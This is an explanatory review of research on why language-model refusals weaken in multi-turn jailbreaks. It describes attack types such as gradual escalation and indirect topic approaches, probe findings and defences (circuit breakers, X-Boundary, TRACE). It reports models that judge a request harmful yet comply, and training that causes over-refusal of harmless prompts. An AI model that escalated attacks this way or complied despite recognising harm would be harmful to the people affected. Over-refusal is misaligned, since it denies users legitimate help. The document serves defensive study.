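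Refusals that don't depend on keywords can still be easy to overcome. A model can't check whether a user is taking a marketing course, and an attacker can give the same explanation as an honest student. A model that is more sensitive to context should over-refuse less, but it will be more robust only if it also judges whether its help would be safe to give to a user who is lying.

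## Why does refusal weaken in later turns, and can training prevent it?

A user has more room to lie in a conversation than in a single prompt. Researchers have proposed several reasons why a model's refusals may weaken as the conversation continues. The user may spread a harmful aim over several messages, so that no single message looks harmful. The model may also tend to continue the pattern of its earlier replies, so a run of helpful replies would make another more likely. And if developers train refusals mostly on single prompts, the model gets few examples of refusing late in a conversation.

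These explanations could all be true at once, but they predict different results. If the content of the conversation matters most, it should be just as effective when an attacker pastes it into one message. If the model's own earlier replies matter most, hiding them from the model should restore its refusals. If the gap in training matters most, adding conversations to the training examples should close it.

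### How quickly does refusal weaken?

*SafeMT* adds another possible explanation, which is that models "forget" their safety rules as a conversation gets longer. Its researchers had other models write conversations of two, four, six and eight turns for each of 2,000 harmful requests, then tested 17 models on them. These are the average ASRs, calculated from the results for each model:

| Single prompt | 2 turns | 4 turns | 6 turns | 8 turns |
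|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.0% | 33.2% | 43.7% | 44.7% | 49.1% |

About four-fifths of the increase had happened by the fourth turn. Gradual forgetting would probably have produced a steadier rise, so how a conversation sets up the request seems to matter more than its length.

The first jump in ASR, from one turn to two, is probably overestimated. Many of the requests came from a pool that three models, including Gemma-3-4B, had refused as single prompts, which lowers the starting ASR for those models and any that behave like them. The conversations also had refusals edited out, so the tested models saw a history in which the assistant had always cooperated. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the assistant's replies from that of the user's messages.

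Other evidence also suggests that length alone does little to weaken refusal. In controlled tests of several multi-turn attacks, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) found in *SoK* that success depended more on how the attacker structured the goal across turns than on equivalent increases in text or messages. In *ALTSTEER*, one harmless exchange before a harmful request barely reduced the model's internal refusal signal.

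### Reading the model's internal state

Each layer of a language model turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called a representation. In Llama-3-8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. Researchers can train a probe, a small separate classifier, to predict a property of the text from these numbers, such as whether the text is harmful.

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) uses probes to study gradual escalation, in which the attacker builds on the model's earlier answers. The Microsoft team tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of it protected by circuit breakers, the defence labelled RR in the 2024 study of human attackers.

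Circuit breakers change how the model represents harmful text. Developers show the model examples of harmful exchanges and train it to minimise

max(0, cos(original representation, new representation))

where cos is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Training therefore continues until the new model's representation of a harmful exchange has nothing in common, by this measure, with the original's. A second part of the training keeps representations of harmless text close to what they were. If the protected model starts to write something harmful, its internal state should no longer support a coherent continuation, and it may produce nonsense instead.

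Circuit breakers worked well against single prompts. Their developers reported an average attack success rate of 3.8% for attack types absent from the training. But when Bullwinkel and colleagues automated gradual escalation, it succeeded 54.2% of the time against the protected model, compared with 64.2% against the original.

The contrast between 3.8% and 54.2% overstates the effect of conversation, because the escalating attacker had up to ten turns and could go back and rephrase a message up to ten times. Comparing 64.2% with 54.2% is fairer, since the attacker was the same. The benefit there was modest, and much of it came from one of the ten harmful goals, on which the attack success rate fell from 55.6% to 7.1%.

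To find out why, Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained a probe for each model on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single-turn exchanges. On held-out tokens, the probes' accuracy was 0.997 for the original model and 0.999 for the protected one. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers appear to have split the data by token, so a probe could have trained on one part of a reply and been tested on another.

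They then wrote five escalating conversations by hand, each of which got a harmful final reply from the protected model. They kept that reply fixed and varied how much of the preceding conversation the model saw. For each version, the probe classified every token of the reply as harmful or harmless.

The probe classified fewer tokens as harmful when the model's input included more of the conversation. The largest drop usually came when the researchers added just one earlier exchange. In two-dimensional plots of two of the conversations, the reply's representations formed a distinct cluster when the input included only the final exchange. They moved towards the region for harmless text as the researchers added more of the conversation. When the researchers replaced the whole conversation with a direct request for the same thing, the probe rated the same reply as much more harmful.

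This may explain why circuit breakers failed to carry over to longer conversations. Their training used single exchanges to change how the model represents harmful text, and was meant to preserve how it represents harmless text. After a gradual escalation, the model represents a harmful reply more like harmless text, so the defence has little effect.

### Is it the turns, or the model's own replies?

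Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two of the explanations more directly by pasting each conversation into a single user message, so that nothing marked the earlier replies as the model's own. The probe results were nearly identical, and the attack generally still worked. This counts against the idea that refusal weakens because of the turns themselves, or because the model stays consistent with replies marked as its own. It also fits the evidence that many multi-turn attacks still work when condensed into one message.

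The content of those earlier replies may still matter, regardless of who appears to have written them. With the replies hidden and only the user's messages left, the share of tokens classified as harmful rose in some conversations and changed little in others. So the evidence that a model's own helpful answers weaken its refusals is mixed, even in this small sample.

The study leaves the cause uncertain for other reasons too. It examined only five conversations, all using one type of attack. All five attacks succeeded, so the study can't show whether the same internal shift also happens when a model goes on to refuse. The researchers acknowledge that the probes might have detected some other difference between escalating conversations and ordinary harmful requests, such as style. Most importantly, they observed the shift in representations but didn't reverse it to see whether the model would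 then refuse.

### Recognising harm without refusing

A later study, *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026), is evidence against the idea that models stop detecting harm. Husieva and Alvarez tested three small open-weight models with three types of multi-turn attack and measured how well the models' representations separated attack conversations from harmless ones. Separation improved as the conversations went on, especially for two of the three attack types. It was also better when the models processed the full conversation rather than only the latest message.

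Husieva and Alvarez compared this signal with a second one, based on the difference between successful and failed attacks, as a rough stand-in for refusal. The two signals were only weakly related. They conclude that multi-turn attacks don't work by suppressing the model's internal representation of harm. In their reading, the model represents the harm, but this has little influence on whether it refuses.

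The two studies may be compatible. The Microsoft team used a probe trained on single exchanges to examine the words of the model's reply, while Husieva and Alvarez examined the end of the user's message, and their most successful measure came from conversations. A model could represent harm in a conversation in a form that a probe trained on single exchanges doesn't detect.

Husieva and Alvarez also mention a simpler explanation for the improvement over time. Attackers tend to state their aims more openly in later turns, which would make those turns easier to classify even if nothing else changed. Attack programs wrote the harmful conversations, so the measure may also partly reflect how those programs write. Like the Microsoft study, this one makes no claim about cause.

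Different attacks affect the refusal signal differently. According to *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026), one attack reduced the model's refusal signal almost to zero after a single turn, while two others left it clearly positive.

Single prompts provide firmer evidence that a model can recognise harm and still comply. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven reasoning models almost always judged correctly whether a request was harmful, yet complied with most of the harmful ones. In one example, a model wrote in its reasoning that a request was unethical and illegal, then fulfilled it because the user had asked.

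### Does training on single prompts protect conversations?

Training is a more direct test than probing, because researchers can change what a model is trained on and measure what improves. If resisting single prompts and resisting multi-turn attacks were one ability, training on single prompts should improve both about equally. If they were entirely separate, it should leave multi-turn ASRs unchanged.

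Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, trained three small models with single-turn circuit breakers, then trained them again with hostile conversations added to the examples. The conversations all came from one type of attack, which approaches the harmful aim indirectly through related topics. Each cell shows the ASR before training, after training on single prompts, and after training on both:

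| Type of attack | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect approach through related topics | 58.5% → 36.5% → 16.5% | 76.0% → 63.0% → 15.5% | 70.0% → 46.0% → 15.0% |
| Harmful aim presented as preventing harm | 25.0% → 5.0% → 0.5% | 39.5% → 11.5% → 5.5% | 49.5% → 28.0% → 11.5% |
| Gradual escalation | 34.0% → 18.0% → 10.0% | 62.0% → 30.0% → 12.0% | 40.0% → 20.0% → 12.0% |

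Training on single prompts reduced the attack success rate in all nine cases, and adding conversations to the training data reduced it further in each case. Single-turn and multi-turn robustness therefore overlap, but only partly.

The added conversations helped most against the type of attack they came from. Training on single prompts alone achieved between 21% and 52% of the total reduction for that attack, depending on the model, compared with between 57% and 82% for the other two types. Some of the apparent benefit of training on conversations may therefore come from practising against one type of attack, rather than from learning to follow any conversation. These shares are approximate, especially for gradual escalation, which was apparently tested with only about 50 attacks per model, judging from the percentages.

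Single-turn circuit breakers also did better against gradual escalation here than in the Microsoft study, cutting the ASR on Llama-3-8B by almost half, compared with about a sixth. The Microsoft attacker may have been more persistent, since it succeeded almost twice as often against the unprotected model.

### The cost in harmless requests refused

Adding conversations to the training had a serious side effect. On PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, Llama-3-8B's over-refusal rate rose from 13.67% before training to 26.00% with single prompts and 52.00% with both. Lu and colleagues also adapted three other training methods to conversations and compared all of them with their own method, X-Boundary. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

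| Training | Harmful compliance, direct requests | ASR, related topics | ASR, gradual escalation | Over-refusal, PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.67% | 58.5% | 34.0% | 13.67% |
| Imitating refusals | 1.25% | 19.5% | 8.0% | 57.33% |
| Preferring refusals to harmful replies | 0.83% | 17.5% | 14.0% | 41.00% |
| Unlearning harmful replies | 5.00% | 38.5% | 12.0% | 35.33% |
| Circuit breakers | 1.67% | 16.5% | 10.0% | 52.00% |
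| X-Boundary | 1.25% | 16.5% | 10.0% | 28.67% |

Three of the four existing methods pushed over-refusal above 40%. (Lu and colleagues write that all four did, but they report 35.33% for unlearning.) They argue that such methods reduce attack success rates partly by making the model refuse indiscriminately.

They trace the problem to the model's representations, where borderline harmless questions lie among the harmful ones, so a method that disrupts the harmful representations also disrupts these harmless ones. This resembles the account of refusal triggers, in which refusal spreads to harmless requests that look like the harmful training examples.

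X-Boundary adds as many as 500 borderline but harmless questions, with helpful answers, to the training data. Its training objective has three parts. The first disrupts representations of harmful exchanges, as circuit breakers do, and the second preserves those of harmless exchanges. The third, which is new, pushes representations of refusals towards right angles with those of helpful answers to borderline questions, so that the model keeps the two separate.

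On Llama-3-8B, X-Boundary matched the ASRs of circuit breakers in the table with just over half as much over-refusal on PHTest, though its over-refusal rate was still twice as high as before training. The result was better on the larger Qwen2.5-14B, where X-Boundary cut the ASR for the related-topics attack from 71.5% to 25.0% and raised over-refusal only from 4.00% to 8.33%, compared with 64.33% for circuit breakers.

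Lu and colleagues measured direct requests, over-refusal and multi-turn attacks on the same models, which the comparisons of existing commercial and open-weight models did not. Their results suggest that frequent refusal is not a sign of robustness. After unlearning, Qwen2.5-7B refused 85.33% of the harmless prompts in PHTest, but the related-topics attack had an ASR of 38.0%. With X-Boundary, the same model refused 15.00% of the harmless prompts, and the attack's ASR was 17.5%. Among the five trained versions of each of the three smaller models, those that refused more harmless prompts tended to have a slightly higher ASR for this attack (ρ between about 0.1 and 0.4), although five versions are too few to establish a pattern.

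Direct requests were not much more informative. The five trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B complied with between 2.92% and 5.42% of them. The percentages suggest a set of 240 requests, which would make the difference about six requests. Their ASRs for the related-topics attack ranged from 15.5% to 38.0%. A test of direct requests would have shown that all five were safer than the untrained model, but it could not have identified the best one.

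Robustness also carried over from conversations to single prompts. For the version trained to imitate refusals, the harmful requests in the training data appeared only in conversations, but compliance with direct requests still fell from 11.67% to 1.25%. This version also had an over-refusal rate of 57.33%, so some of that improvement probably came from refusing more requests of all kinds.

### Judging the whole conversation before each reply

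*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to assess the conversation in writing before answering each message. The model lists any signs of manipulation, then rates an innocent and a hostile interpretation of the user's intent from 1 to 10. It combines these into a risk score from 1 to 5, which determines whether it answers fully, answers cautiously or declines.

The training data included about 4,000 hostile conversations from five types of attack, 2,400 ordinary conversations and 600 harmless conversations on sensitive subjects. In the first stage, the model imitated assessments written mostly by Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the second, reinforcement learning rewarded it for scoring the risk correctly, identifying the right signs and replying appropriately. Underestimating the risk by one point was penalized twice as heavily as overestimating it by one point. Refusing a harmless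 request also earned the lowest score for the reply, so the model had to become safer without refusing everything.

The table compares the results with those of STAIR, an earlier defence that also reasons before answering but was built for single prompts. The averages for the two groups of attacks are calculated from the published results. Compliance is the share of harmless but harmful-looking prompts that the model answered fully.

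| Model | ASR, five attack types in TRACE's training | ASR, two types absent from it | Compliance, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.0% | 64.6% | 93.0% |
| STAIR | 35.2% | 22.1% | 53.1% |
| TRACE, first stage | 27.8% | 32.1% | 90.1% |
| TRACE, both stages | 12.5% | 19.6% | 93.3% |

Across all seven attacks, TRACE reduced the average attack success rate from 74.9% to 14.5% with no loss of compliance on harmless prompts. Moving the threshold for refusal could not have reduced the attack success rate without also reducing compliance. The same training reduced Qwen3-8B's average attack success rate from 77.0% to 13.8%.

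The gains also held against two attack types absent from the training. The success rate fell from 80.8% to 20.0% for attacks that start with small requests and work up to larger ones, and from 48.3% to 19.2% for the other type. The reduction was about 70%, compared with 84% for the familiar types. However, the model had been trained to detect 11 signs of manipulation, including gradual escalation, so the unfamiliar attacks were not entirely new to it.

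STAIR was about as robust as TRACE on the two attack types that TRACE had not trained on, with a difference small enough to be chance. TRACE's clearest advantage on these attacks was that it could resist them while refusing fewer harmless prompts than STAIR, which refused nearly half. This suggests that reasoning about single prompts can provide considerable protection in conversation, and that the wider range of training examples used by Miah and colleagues helped TRACE avoid refusing so many harmless prompts.

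TRACE also made the model more robust to single prompts. An automated attacker given ten independent attempts at each request succeeded on 90.8% of requests before training and 38.3% afterwards. With three attempts, its success rate fell from 67.5% to 11.7%.

The model also became more cautious as attacks went on. It answered fully in 97% of first turns but declined in 76% of seventh turns. The 76% figure probably overstates the model's reliability, because some attacks stop when they succeed and would be missing from the sample by the seventh turn.

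The main gap in the evidence concerns over-refusal in conversation, because both tests of harmless requests used single prompts. The model almost never found signs of manipulation in harmless conversations, but Miah and colleagues describe these as fully benign. A nurse asking increasingly specific questions about overdoses would be a harder case, since the conversation might look like an escalating attack.

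*SafeMT* shows that this risk is real for another kind of defence, a separate model trained to infer the user's aim from the whole conversation and remind the chat model of the relevant safety rules. This defence lowered ASRs for most of the chat models tested, but it also made some of them, especially the two Llama 3.2 models, refuse too often.

### Changing how a model reasons

In and colleagues greatly improved refusal in conversations without training on any conversations. They argue that reasoning models comply with requests they identify as harmful because training on mathematics and coding has taught them to restate a problem and then solve it. The researchers therefore added a step between restating and solving, in which the model states whether the request is harmful and, if it is, refuses without further reasoning.

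They trained reasoning models of several sizes on about 900 harmful and 100 harmless single prompts. When requests escalated gradually, the average share of conversations with a harmful result fell from 52.5% before training to 15% after it. By their account, the trained models often detected when the questions began to turn towards the harmful aim and refused at that point.

The test was small, with ten goals for each of four models, and successful attacks fell from 21 to six out of 40. Some of the goals were also mild, such as a profane rant about inflation. STAR-1, another method trained on 1,000 examples, allowed nine successes, and a difference of three could easily be chance. All nine were on the two larger models, whereas the new method's six were split evenly between the larger and smaller models.

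The result may help explain why reasoning made Grok 4.1 Fast more robust in Cisco's tests, while the reasoning models that In and colleagues started with were so easy to misuse. Extra reasoning gives a model the chance to judge a request, but the model may not do so unless it has been trained to.

Training on 1,000 examples again caused over-refusal. The seven-billion-parameter model went from refusing none of XSTest's harmless prompts to refusing 31.6%. Training on 3,000 examples instead lowered the rate to 2.4% without making the model more likely to comply with harmful single prompts. But the results for conversations come from the models trained on 1,000 examples, so they don't show whether a model trained on 3,000 would resist gradual escalation equally well.

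The results also depended on the mix of examples. When harmless prompts made up half of the 1,000 examples instead of a tenth, over-refusal fell to 2%, but the average rate of harmful compliance rose from 14.3% to 73.4%, close to the untrained model's 82.2%.

### Attackers who know the defence

The tests of X-Boundary, TRACE and the new reasoning structure all used existing attacks. Some of these attacks adapted to the model's replies, but none was redesigned to defeat the defence being tested. Attacks redesigned in this way are a much harder test. Nasr and colleagues used them against published defences, and most of those defences failed.

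TRACE may be particularly exposed to this kind of attack. Miah and colleagues warn that someone who knew its list of warning signs could write messages that avoid them, or try to manipulate the written assessment directly. Its ASR of about 20% against unfamiliar attacks is good evidence that the training generalises to other existing methods, but an attacker who had studied the defence would probably succeed more often.
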